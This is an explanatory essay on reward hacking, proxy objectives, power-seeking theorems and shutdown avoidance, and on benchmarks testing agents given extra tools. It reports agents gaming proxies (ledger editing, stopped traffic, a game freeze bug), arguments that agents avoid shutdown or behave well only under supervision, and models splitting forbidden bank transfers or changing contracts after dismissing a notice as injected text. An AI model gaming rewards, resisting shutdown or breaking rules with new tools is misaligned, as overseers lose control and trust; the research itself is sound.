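Developers of AI systems face the teachers' problem when they use *reinforcement learning* to train an agent by trial and error. The agent tries something, a program gives the result a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers usually can't score what they want, so they use a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that stands in for it. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

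Some kinds of reward hacking are possible only if the agent can take a particular kind of action. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories of reward hacking, including reward tampering, where the agent interferes directly with the mechanism that produces the reward. An agent without access to that mechanism can't tamper with it, however badly its designers chose the proxy for their goal.

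### When a proxy is safe to pursue

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when an agent can pursue a proxy without any risk of making things worse. They use *true reward* to mean what the designer wants. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every situation the agent might meet. A *deterministic* policy always picks the same act in the same situation, while a *stochastic* policy may choose at random with fixed probabilities.

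Take a set of policies, and write *J* for the average total reward that a policy earns. The proxy is *hackable* on that set if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*ₚᵣₒₓᵧ(π) < *J*ₚᵣₒₓᵧ(π′) and *J*ₜᵣᵤₑ(π) > *J*ₜᵣᵤₑ(π′).

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. A proxy that scores every policy the same is unhackable, but only trivially, because it gives the agent nothing to aim for.

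Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, it is unhackable. The robot may skip the kitchen, but it can't raise its proxy score by doing something the owner likes less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two clean.

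Under this definition, whether a proxy is hackable depends on the set of policies available to the agent. If two policies in the set already make the proxy hackable, adding more policies doesn't remove them. Giving an agent more options can therefore make an unhackable proxy hackable, but never the reverse.

Suppose an agent pays a company's 100 invoices. The company wants them paid correctly, but the proxy is the number marked as paid in the ledger. At first, the agent can follow any of three policies. Then a developer gives it permission to edit the ledger, which makes a fourth possible.

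| Policy | Marked as paid (proxy) | Paid correctly (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pay the invoices that managers have approved | 50 | 50 |
| Chase managers for more approvals, then pay | 80 | 70 |
| Edit the ledger to mark everything as paid | 100 | 0 |

The proxy is imperfect, since chasing approvals leads to ten faulty payments, but it ranks the first three policies in the same order as the true score. Once the agent can edit the ledger, the policy with the highest proxy score is as bad for the company as doing nothing, even though the proxy and the agent's eagerness to score well on it haven't changed.

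### Why randomness makes almost every proxy hackable

The proxy was safe on the first three policies only because the agent had to pick one of them. Suppose it may also choose at random, chasing approvals with a probability of 70% and doing nothing otherwise. On average, it then marks 56 invoices and pays 49 correctly. This is better on the proxy than paying the approved invoices (56 against 50) but worse for the company (49 against 50). The proxy is now hackable, although the agent has no new actions.

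This happens because the proxy and the true reward place the middle policy at different points between the worst and the best. Paying the approved invoices earns 62.5% (50/80) of the best proxy score but about 71% (50/70) of the best true score. If an agent randomly chooses between the best and worst policies, and picks the best with a probability between those two figures, it scores higher on the proxy than the middle policy but lower on the true reward. This can be prevented only if the percentages match, and if they match for every policy, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order.

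Skalse and colleagues use this argument for agents that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. It doesn't directly cover agents that make a new random choice at each step. An agent that tosses one coin to decide whether to walk left or right down a hallway will reach an end, but one that tosses a coin at every step may wander in the middle. Skalse and colleagues need a more geometric proof for agents that choose randomly at every step.

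The average reward of a policy depends on how often it leads the agent to take each action in each situation. We can use those frequencies as coordinates, so that each policy is a point on a map. A reward function is then like a flat, tilted surface above the map, and policies under the higher parts earn more. If the proxy and the true reward tilt in different directions, there is always a small step on the map that goes up the proxy surface and down the true one. The proxy is hackable because switching between the policies at the two ends of that step raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The exceptions are a proxy surface that is level and one that tilts in exactly the same direction as the true reward.

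So, over all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy is either trivial or *equivalent* to the true reward, meaning that it ranks all policies in the same order. (Skalse and colleagues mention only the trivial case in their abstract, but their formal result allows both.) The same holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still leave room for a small step in any direction.

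A finite set of policies consists of separate points with gaps between them, so the proxy surface can tilt slightly differently from the true one without reversing the order of any two points. Skalse and colleagues prove that, as long as the policies don't all lead to the same behaviour, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. To find one, they start with the true reward and gradually turn it towards a reward that reverses one of its rankings. Two policies must tie before they can swap places. At the first tie, the turned reward gives those two policies the same value but hasn't yet reversed the order of any pair. Similarly, the cleaning robot's proxy that leaves out the kitchen ties cleaning the kitchen with doing nothing and reverses no ranking.

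### How much the theorem should worry anyone

The definition counts any reversal, however small or unlikely, so the result is less alarming than it first looks. In the invoice example, randomness means that one fewer invoice in a hundred is paid correctly, and an agent trying to maximise the proxy would chase approvals every time anyway. If the agent edits the ledger, no invoices are paid correctly, yet the definition puts both cases in the same category.

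Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. Training is unlikely to find such policies. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change. They still conclude that designers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting either the set of possible policies or how hard the agent optimises.

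Laidlaw and colleagues propose a weaker definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy is to pay the approved invoices, optimising the proxy isn't reward hacking while the agent can't edit the ledger, because the best policy for the proxy is to chase approvals, which raises correct payments from 50 to 70. Once the agent can edit the ledger, optimising the proxy reduces correct payments from 50 to zero. The definition therefore identifies ledger editing as the option that leads to reward hacking.

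The weaker definition also allows more useful guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that a proxy repaired by its method isn't hackable in this weaker sense, so optimising the proxy does no worse than the policy used for comparison. Under the stricter definition, a designer who allows all stochastic policies would need a proxy that ranks every policy perfectly.

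### Simulated agents with finer controls and larger networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early set of experiments, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured how the true reward changes as agents become more capable. They built nine flawed proxies for the true reward across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a proxy and also scored it on the true reward. To vary capability, they mostly changed the size of the neural network that chose the agent's actions, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied training length, the accuracy of the agent's observations and how finely it could adjust its actions.

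As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four cases. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others a little. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road permanently. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

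An option set contains only what an agent can actually carry out, and an agent can't deliberately carry out a strategy it never finds. In this sense the larger networks had a new option, even though stopping the cars was physically possible for the small networks too. Pan and colleagues similarly describe an agent's power as the range of policies it can effectively search. The comparison still isn't a clean test of opportunity, because a larger network is a different agent as well as a more able one.

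The test of how finely agents could adjust their actions comes closer to changing only their options. Pan and colleagues rounded a traffic agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a set step, and kept the size of its neural network fixed. A smaller step gave the agent more accelerations to choose from. As the step shrank, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly the same.

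This result fits the claim that extra options are dangerous when the goal is imperfect, but it doesn't quite match the invoice example, where the new option does harm because it scores better on the proxy. Here the proxy score hardly changed. Perhaps many ways of driving scored about equally well on the proxy, and finer control added more of them that were bad for journey times. The evidence also comes from a single task, and each agent trained with its own level of control, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent that has already finished learning gets new options.

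More capable agents didn't always do worse. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and treated the ordinary game score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and generally scored higher on both rewards. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without moving.

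The abrupt drops would have been hard to predict from the true reward of the smaller networks. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector did worse than guessing, or only slightly better, on at least one task.

These were small agents in simulators, and they came before language-model agents with tools. Later tests measure how often language models take shortcuts of this kind.

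### Options that an agent never had in training

In most of Pan and colleagues' tests, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even where the agents ended up hacking the proxy. The correlation was generally lower for fully trained agents than for agents at the start of training. A correlation depends on the behaviour that produces the data, so a proxy can track the true reward closely across everything an agent currently does and still diverge from it when the agent does something new.

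The same gap limits what we can learn from an agent's good conduct. Let *A* be the acts available during training, and let *x* be an act that becomes available only afterwards. Suppose two agents would choose identically from any set of options drawn from *A*, but only one would use *x* if it were available. They earn the same rewards throughout training, so we can't tell from their scores or their good conduct there which one would use *x*.

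Suppose one invoice agent has learned to get suppliers paid correctly, and another has learned to get invoices marked as paid. As long as neither can edit the ledger, both chase approvals, because that is the best way to achieve either goal. A manager could watch them for a year without seeing any difference. Once they can edit the ledger, the second agent marks every invoice as paid, while the first keeps chasing approvals. More training without ledger access wouldn't have helped, because the two agents would have kept behaving alike.

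The leader experiments suggest that people may have the same problem. Leaders with higher honesty scores tended to behave better at first, but higher scores did not clearly protect against misconduct once leaders gained power.

One reply is that agents learn rules that apply to new cases, rather than a separate response to each act. A child who learns not to take sweets from a shop doesn't need a second lesson about pencils. An agent trained not to pay unapproved invoices may have learned something like "don't go around the managers", which would also rule out misusing the ledger. A language model has an advantage here because it has already read a great deal about accounting fraud by the time it is able to commit it.

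This reply is right but incomplete. The argument from untested options shows only that training doesn't logically settle what an agent will do with *x*, not that the agent will probably do something bad. If it did, the same reasoning would lead us to conclude, wrongly, that a pupil's practice on a hundred sums is no evidence of how they will do on the next one.

An agent that generalises well must also have learned the right rule. "Get suppliers paid" and "get invoices marked as paid" are equally general, and both apply to the ledger. An agent that learned the second rule instead of the first would extend it to new acts just as competently. A similar concern applies to rewards that a system learns from data, which supporters value partly because they can generalise to new settings. Because such rewards are almost certainly hackable, Skalse and colleagues advise using them only to learn a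 policy in a safe, controlled setting, and checking that policy before deploying it.

Researchers can find out which rule an agent has learned by withholding some options during training. For example, they could train the agent without any way to alter records, then compare how the same weights behave with and without one. The candidate rules must lead to different actions once the new option is available, as when editing the ledger raises the proxy score but leaves suppliers unpaid. The agent must also be able to use the option. If it never works out how to edit the ledger, its good behaviour shows only a lack of skill. And it shouldn't be able to tell that it is being tested, since it might behave well only for the test.

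Testing one new option would prove little, so the researchers would need to test many, some similar to what the agent met in training and others very different. If violations stay rare even for the very different options, the agent has probably learned a rule that covers them. If violations become more common as the options get less similar to training, the agent's good conduct was tied to the actions it practised there.

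Even a perfect test result applies only to the kinds of options tested. Suppose an agent commits no violations in 300 independent trials, each with a new option drawn at random from some large collection. If its true violation rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The researchers could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for options in that collection. They would have no such figure for a tool that lets the agent do a kind of thing nobody thought to include.

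## Whether goal-directed agents seek out more options

In the cases so far, somebody else gave the agent new options. The owner handed over the key, the researchers added a fourth way to split the money, and a developer gave the invoice agent access to the ledger. But agents can also seek new options themselves, as when a clerk asks for a key. If agents with very different goals tend to do this, they will come across more opportunities for misconduct, even if none of them set out to find any.

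In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general reason to expect goal-directed agents to seek out more options. Some things, such as money or staying alive, help with almost any final goal, so agents with many different goals are likely to pursue them. He called this *instrumental convergence*. Sceptics replied that people who worry about power-hungry machines are projecting human drives onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) by proving what one idealised kind of agent would do.

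### A measure of power

The proofs concern a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in one of a finite number of states and takes an action. Only the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function*, *R*, represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number.

The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. A reward *t* steps away counts γ*ᵗ* times as much as a reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and with γ = 0.99 for about 90%. An *optimal policy* earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. *V*\*(*s*) is that total when the agent starts in state *s*.

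If we know an agent's goal, *V*\*(*s*) tells us how well it can do from *s*. Power is usually more general than that, since a rich person can do well at many different things. Turner and colleagues therefore draw the reward function at random from some probability distribution and take an average:

POWER(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where E means the average over reward functions. They subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns a total over an endless future into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

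POWER measures what an agent could achieve from a state across many goals. Adding an option to the state never lowers its POWER if everything else stays the same, because the agent can still do whatever was best before. POWER doesn't measure rank or control over other people, who appear in the model only if its designer includes their reactions in the probabilities.

### Two rooms

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a door to a small room and a door to a large one. The small room leads to one final state and the large room to three. Once the agent reaches a final state, it stays there. Each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

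An agent that leaves a room for a final state with reward *r* collects γ*r* + γ²*r* + …, which comes to γ*r*/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves *r*. The POWER of the small room is therefore the average of a single random reward, or 1/2. In the large room the agent can pick the best of three final states, so POWER is the average of the highest of three random rewards. The highest is above *x* unless all three are below it, which has probability *x*³. The average is

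∫₀¹ (1 − *x*³) d*x* = 3/4.

From the corridor, a very patient agent, with γ close to 1, enters the room that leads to the best of the four final states, because it cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the agent picks the large room with probability 3/4. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next step, so the large room's extra options don't attract it. It compares the rewards of the two rooms themselves and picks each room half the time.

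Suppose a builder adds a fourth door to the large room, leading to a fifth final state. A patient agent now picks the large room with probability 4/5, and the new door is its best choice with probability 1/5. Most agents that use the new door would have entered the large room anyway. An agent switches rooms only if the small room was best before and the new state is better still, which is true of 1/4 × 1/5, or 5%, of agents. These agents account for the entire rise from 75% to 80%, so, as with the clerk, only agents that use the new option change what they do.

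### What "most goals" means

These percentages depend on how we chose the rewards. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on a particular distribution, so they counted rearrangements instead. For example, the rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can be assigned to the four original final states in 24 different orders. The large room leads to the 0.9 reward in 18 of these orders, and the small room does in the other six. The counts are the same for any four different rewards.

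Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" to mean that, within every such family of rearrangements, at least as many reward functions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

The theorem applies only if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that we can relabel the states so that everything the agent could do from the small room matches something it could do from the large room. The two rooms meet this condition because any of the large room's final states can stand in for the small room's only one.

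Under such conditions, Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more POWER, and that actions which keep more options open tend to be optimal. Optimal agents don't seek POWER by definition, since an action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. A traveller can reach more places from an international airport than from a village station, but the airport is a detour if most of the places she might want to visit are on the railway line. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal.

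Their best-known application is to shutdown. Designers often model a switched-off agent as being in a single state that it can never leave. If the agent could settle in several other states instead, a policy that maximises long-run average reward avoids shutdown for most reward functions. In the game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

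Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They don't prove this, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Real agents rarely find the best policy. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent knows about. On that measure, an agent gains no power from states it would never work out how to reach, much as Pan and colleagues' smaller networks gained nothing from a traffic trick they never found.

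Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider decision procedures with adjustable settings, such as the value assigned to each outcome. A procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead it to the first set, rearranging those settings in a particular way leads it to the second.

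In a simplified Pac-Man, the agent can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose it values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order and goes for the 10. Two of the six possible orders put the 10 on death. Swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's turns these two into four different orders that favour survival, so those orders outnumber the others two to one. More generally, if *n* different swaps all work this way and never produce the same result, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set of outcomes as to the smaller one.

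The theorem covers many agents that don't maximise anything perfectly. An agent that experiments for a while and then repeats what worked best can be retargetable, but a "stubborn" agent that chooses death whatever its settings is not. An agent that picks its final outcome at random also counts as retargetable. It survives two times out of three because it is alive in two of the three outcomes. An agent can therefore "seek power" in the theorem's sense without any motive to keep its options open.

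Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable learning algorithms to be more retargetable. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. DQN, an early algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no rearrangement of the rewards could make it leave. A better algorithm might explore far enough to find a sword in another room. If it stays in the first room because it values the key there more than the sword, swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. Developers want agents they can direct towards many different tasks, and this flexibility makes the theorem apply.

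The result also depends on whether the settings rank outcomes or moves. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves, one of which is climbing down a ladder. If an agent ranks moves, most of its possible rankings favour one of the other four, even in a version of the game where climbing down is the only way to survive. Turner and Tadepalli consider such agents less worrying, but also less useful.

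They add a caveat, based on Turner's own later writing, that rewards change an agent during training but don't guarantee that it will pursue reward in new situations. A theorem about reward functions may therefore have little bearing on a trained agent unless the agent's rewards also shape the goals it learns.

### What training leaves open

Developers train agents until they behave well rather than picking their goals at random, and this training should rule out many bad goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what the remaining goals have in common.

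They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far end might have learned either to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The goals of the two invoice agents in the previous section, getting suppliers paid and getting invoices marked as paid, are a similar pair.

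Suppose a trained agent then reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It never visited these states in training, so we can rearrange their rewards without changing how it behaved in training. If a goal makes shutting down the best choice, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to. The agent then carries on, because it can earn the higher reward repeatedly instead of earning the lower one once by shutting down. If there are *n* states that it could return to often enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in the set lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine such states.

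Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent must learn a goal, and be equally likely to learn any goal in the set. There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative. The agent must also care enough about the future, and be unable to return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. This means training has taught the agent nothing about how to value states it hasn't seen. But an agent that had learned to do what its operators ask would probably shut down when asked, even in an unfamiliar place. The theorem shows that an agent can behave well in training and still avoid shutdown later, but the 90% figure is not a forecast.

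### Whether real goals are anything like random

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this way of reasoning in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean that he was close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would make most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one.

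Turner and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. But they add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find.

A stronger reply is that training might make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with bad goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Training would reward this good behaviour and so reinforce the bad goals behind it. If so, real goals would be worse than neutral ones. The argument depends on the agent already having such goals and being able to recognise when it is under supervision.

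Thorstad thinks modern language models give reason for optimism, because they understand a good deal about morality and what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understood the problem with the instruction, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do with powerful tools halfway through a difficult task.

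Thorstad also objects that the probability of an agent choosing a room can depend on how we count the options. Suppose we divide the small room's only final state into six that differ only in how many sheep the agent is counting. Six of the nine final states are then in the small room, so a patient agent picks that room with probability 2/3 if the states' rewards are independent. If the agent values all six equally, the probability is 1/4, as it was before the division.

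Thorstad's version of this example, Dreamland, replaces shutdown with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Taken literally, the theorem implies that most agents will choose Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make agents safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same. That reply seems right, but it limits what the theorems can predict. We should count only the outcomes that an agent's goal distinguishes, which requires knowing something about the goal.

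### When neither set of options is larger

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the claim. In his model, each of an agent's options is a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers a larger set of lotteries. Tarsney assumes only that the agent's goal is generated at random without favouring particular outcomes in advance, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

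If one position offers every lottery another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, the agent chooses that position with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money and computing power might extend an agent's options in this way, though he admits this is an idealisation.

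One could object that results like these are true almost by definition. Tarsney quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that if "power" just means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, of course power is useful. Tarsney replies that a simple result can still be informative, as long as we remember that most real choices involve trade-offs.

He also shows how trade-offs limit the result. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and face equal chances of the other three. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the expected value of each position for two kinds of agent, both of which value good outcomes at 1 and bad ones at 0.

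| Agent's goal | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the power to avoid it, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the power to bring it about. We can't say which position agents tend to choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

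He concludes that the theory predicts most when an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. It predicts much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and have to give things up to get power. In an office, the easiest case for the theory would be a choice between two tools, one of which does everything the other does and more. Experiments are needed to show whether real agents pick a stronger tool than they need.

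### When an agent prefers fewer options

Sometimes people are better off giving up an option. The clerk might refuse a key to the safe so that nobody can suspect her if money goes missing. Her refusal can be consistent with the theorems. If holding the key would put her job at risk, refusing it may preserve more options than it gives up. Applying the theorems requires counting everything a choice leads to, including how other people react.

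It's harder to explain a clerk who refuses the key because she is afraid she might use it. Tarsney assumes that agents are certain that their goals won't change and that they will keep choosing what best serves those goals. Turner and colleagues likewise study policies that are optimal at every later step. Such agents have no reason to protect themselves from their future choices, but an agent that doubts its future choices can sensibly prefer fewer options.

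An agent might also dislike having power. Tarsney acknowledges that if agents can have such an aversion, we can never be certain that one will seek power. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should consider an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion, so agents could still tend to seek power overall. This again relies on our ignorance about the agent. Developers could try to train an aversion to power, and then the two would no longer be equally likely.

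Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also studies agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that they are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, which could sometimes favour committing early over waiting. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options. Gallow doubts, however, that this would lead an agent to disempower humanity, partly because it would then have fewer agents to interact with.

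### From more options to misconduct

Even if all these objections fail and a patient agent with an unknown goal does tend to enter the large room, we can't infer from the theorems whether it will do anything wrong there.

Suppose the fourth door in the large room is forbidden and the other three are harmless. An agent with random rewards enters the room with probability 4/5 and uses the forbidden door with probability 1/5. An otherwise identical agent that always ranks the forbidden door last enters with probability 3/4, to reach the harmless doors, and never uses the forbidden one. The two agents would look nearly the same to someone who saw only which room each entered.

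Even the 1/5 depends on the agent being indifferent to the rule. If the rewards are independent, such an agent is as likely to prefer the forbidden door as any other. If the large room had 16 forbidden doors instead of one, the indifferent agent would use a forbidden door with probability 16/20, or 80%, while the agent that ranks forbidden doors last would still never use one.

Thorstad separates the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The amount of power matters too. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying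 all their rivals because they may care at least a little about the people in rival countries.

An agent can also do harm while acquiring options, for example by taking resources from someone else. But gaining power doesn't always take it away from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept anyone's suggestion. Each of them has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's power. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

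To conclude that agents that seek more options will misuse them, we also have to assume something about their disposition. The agent must prefer some harmful or forbidden act, either in acquiring the options or in using them, to every permitted alternative, even after accounting for the expected penalty and how much it minds the act itself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) allows for this kind of assumption by tying the danger to agents whose objectives are "problematic". An imperfect proxy objective is one thing that could make the assumption true. Researchers can't establish it by counting options, so they have to put a forbidden option within an agent's reach and see whether the agent takes it.

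## Tests that give language-model agents extra tools or shortcuts

Researchers test what agents do with new options by building simulated workplaces. They give an agent an ordinary job, make a harmful or forbidden act possible, and count how often the agent commits it. Some tests let a model take actions where it could previously only write text. Others offer stronger tools than the job needs, or a shortcut that breaks a rule. A few add no options but make the permitted way of doing the job fail, and these have produced some of the largest effects.

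### From writing about payments to making them

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models a tool for moving money in a simulated bank. The bank's policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment to get round it. Some requests were plain, while others presented the payment as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed an administrator's authority or described an emergency.

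Each of the two models handled requests in three set-ups. In the first, it had no tools and could only reply in text. In the second, it had a transfer tool that worked even for forbidden transfers. In the third, it had the same tool, but forbidden transfers were blocked. Each model handled 50 requests of each of five kinds in every set-up, for a total of 1,500 trials. The table shows how often each model made or attempted a forbidden transfer when it had the tool.

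| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claims authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

The text-only trials were bound to show a violation rate of zero, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, whatever its disposition. Yu and colleagues contrast this zero with the rates in the trials with tools, and conclude that access to tools drives the violations. But in this comparison, any violations in the trials with tools would look like an effect of the tool.

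Llama's written answers were a poor guide to its actions. Without tools, it never gave an answer that broke the policy, but with the tool, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of the plain requests.

The results for Mistral are less clear. In Yu and colleagues' own figures for the text-only trials, Mistral's written answers broke the policy in 2% of the requests that claimed authority, and in 18% of those that required arithmetic or described an emergency, although their abstract reports "perfect compliance" for both models. For emergencies, Mistral's rate of forbidden transfers with the tool was also 18%, so there is no sign that the tool made it less compliant in those cases. With plain requests, it never misused the tool.

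The study covers only one kind of task and two older open-weight models, whose developers publish their weights. Another problem, as with the invoice agent, is that providing a transfer tool may imply that the model's job is to make transfers.

### Attempted and completed violations

An attempted violation counts as a violation, even when it is blocked, because it is evidence of what the agent would have done without the block. A blocked transfer, for example, harms nobody, so if a guard stops every attempt, an agent that tries to break a rule every day can have the same record of harm as one that never tries.

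Yu and colleagues tested Llama on requests that required arithmetic. The model attempted a forbidden transfer in 82 of 100 trials and completed the transfer in 41. They argue that external guards were hiding about half of the unsafe behaviour.

The gap between Llama's 82 attempted and 41 completed transfers may come entirely from the researchers' choice to block transfers in half of the trials. Llama would have completed exactly half of its attempts if it tried a forbidden transfer in 41 of 50 trials with blocking and 41 of 50 without. In that case, the gap would not show how often guards stop agents elsewhere.

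One of their examples is also puzzling. When asked to move $2,000, the agent made two transfers of $1,000 in the set-up that allowed violations, but tried to send the full amount in the set-up that blocked them. The two set-ups should have looked identical to the agent until it made a transfer, and the researchers had switched off the randomness in its choice of words, so its first request should have been the same in both.

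### Agents that were safe because they could do very little

Li, Choe and colleagues (*CLAWSBENCH*, 2026) also measured what happens when agents become able to act, but with six newer models and more realistic work. They built simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. In 24 of their 44 tasks, the agent could do harm along the way, such as by forwarding confidential figures to an outsider.

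All six models ran in the same *harness*, the program that carries out a model's requests to use tools. The researchers then added instructions for operating the services and a prompt with ten rules, five of them about safety. Without these additions, agents completed 0% to 8% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 0% to 4% of the safety trials. With both, they completed 39% to 63% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 7% to 23% of the safety trials.

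The agents could reach the services from the start, but without instructions they often made up commands. The instructions therefore gave them more options, much as a larger network did for the simulated traffic agents of Pan and colleagues. Li and colleagues distinguish agents that are safe because they can't act from agents that are safe because they are careful. To tell the two apart, they also counted how often an agent completed a safety task without doing harm, which happened in at most 2% of trials without the additions.

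In some cases the researchers tested the two additions separately. The operating instructions tended to raise the rate of unsafe actions, and the ten rules tended to offset the increase. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Google's own harness, the rate was 48% with the instructions alone and 33% with both. But the rules could also lead to unsafe actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a legal notice telling staff not to amend some contracts yet. The rules told it to ignore instructions planted in documents, so it classified the notice as one of these and changed all five contracts.

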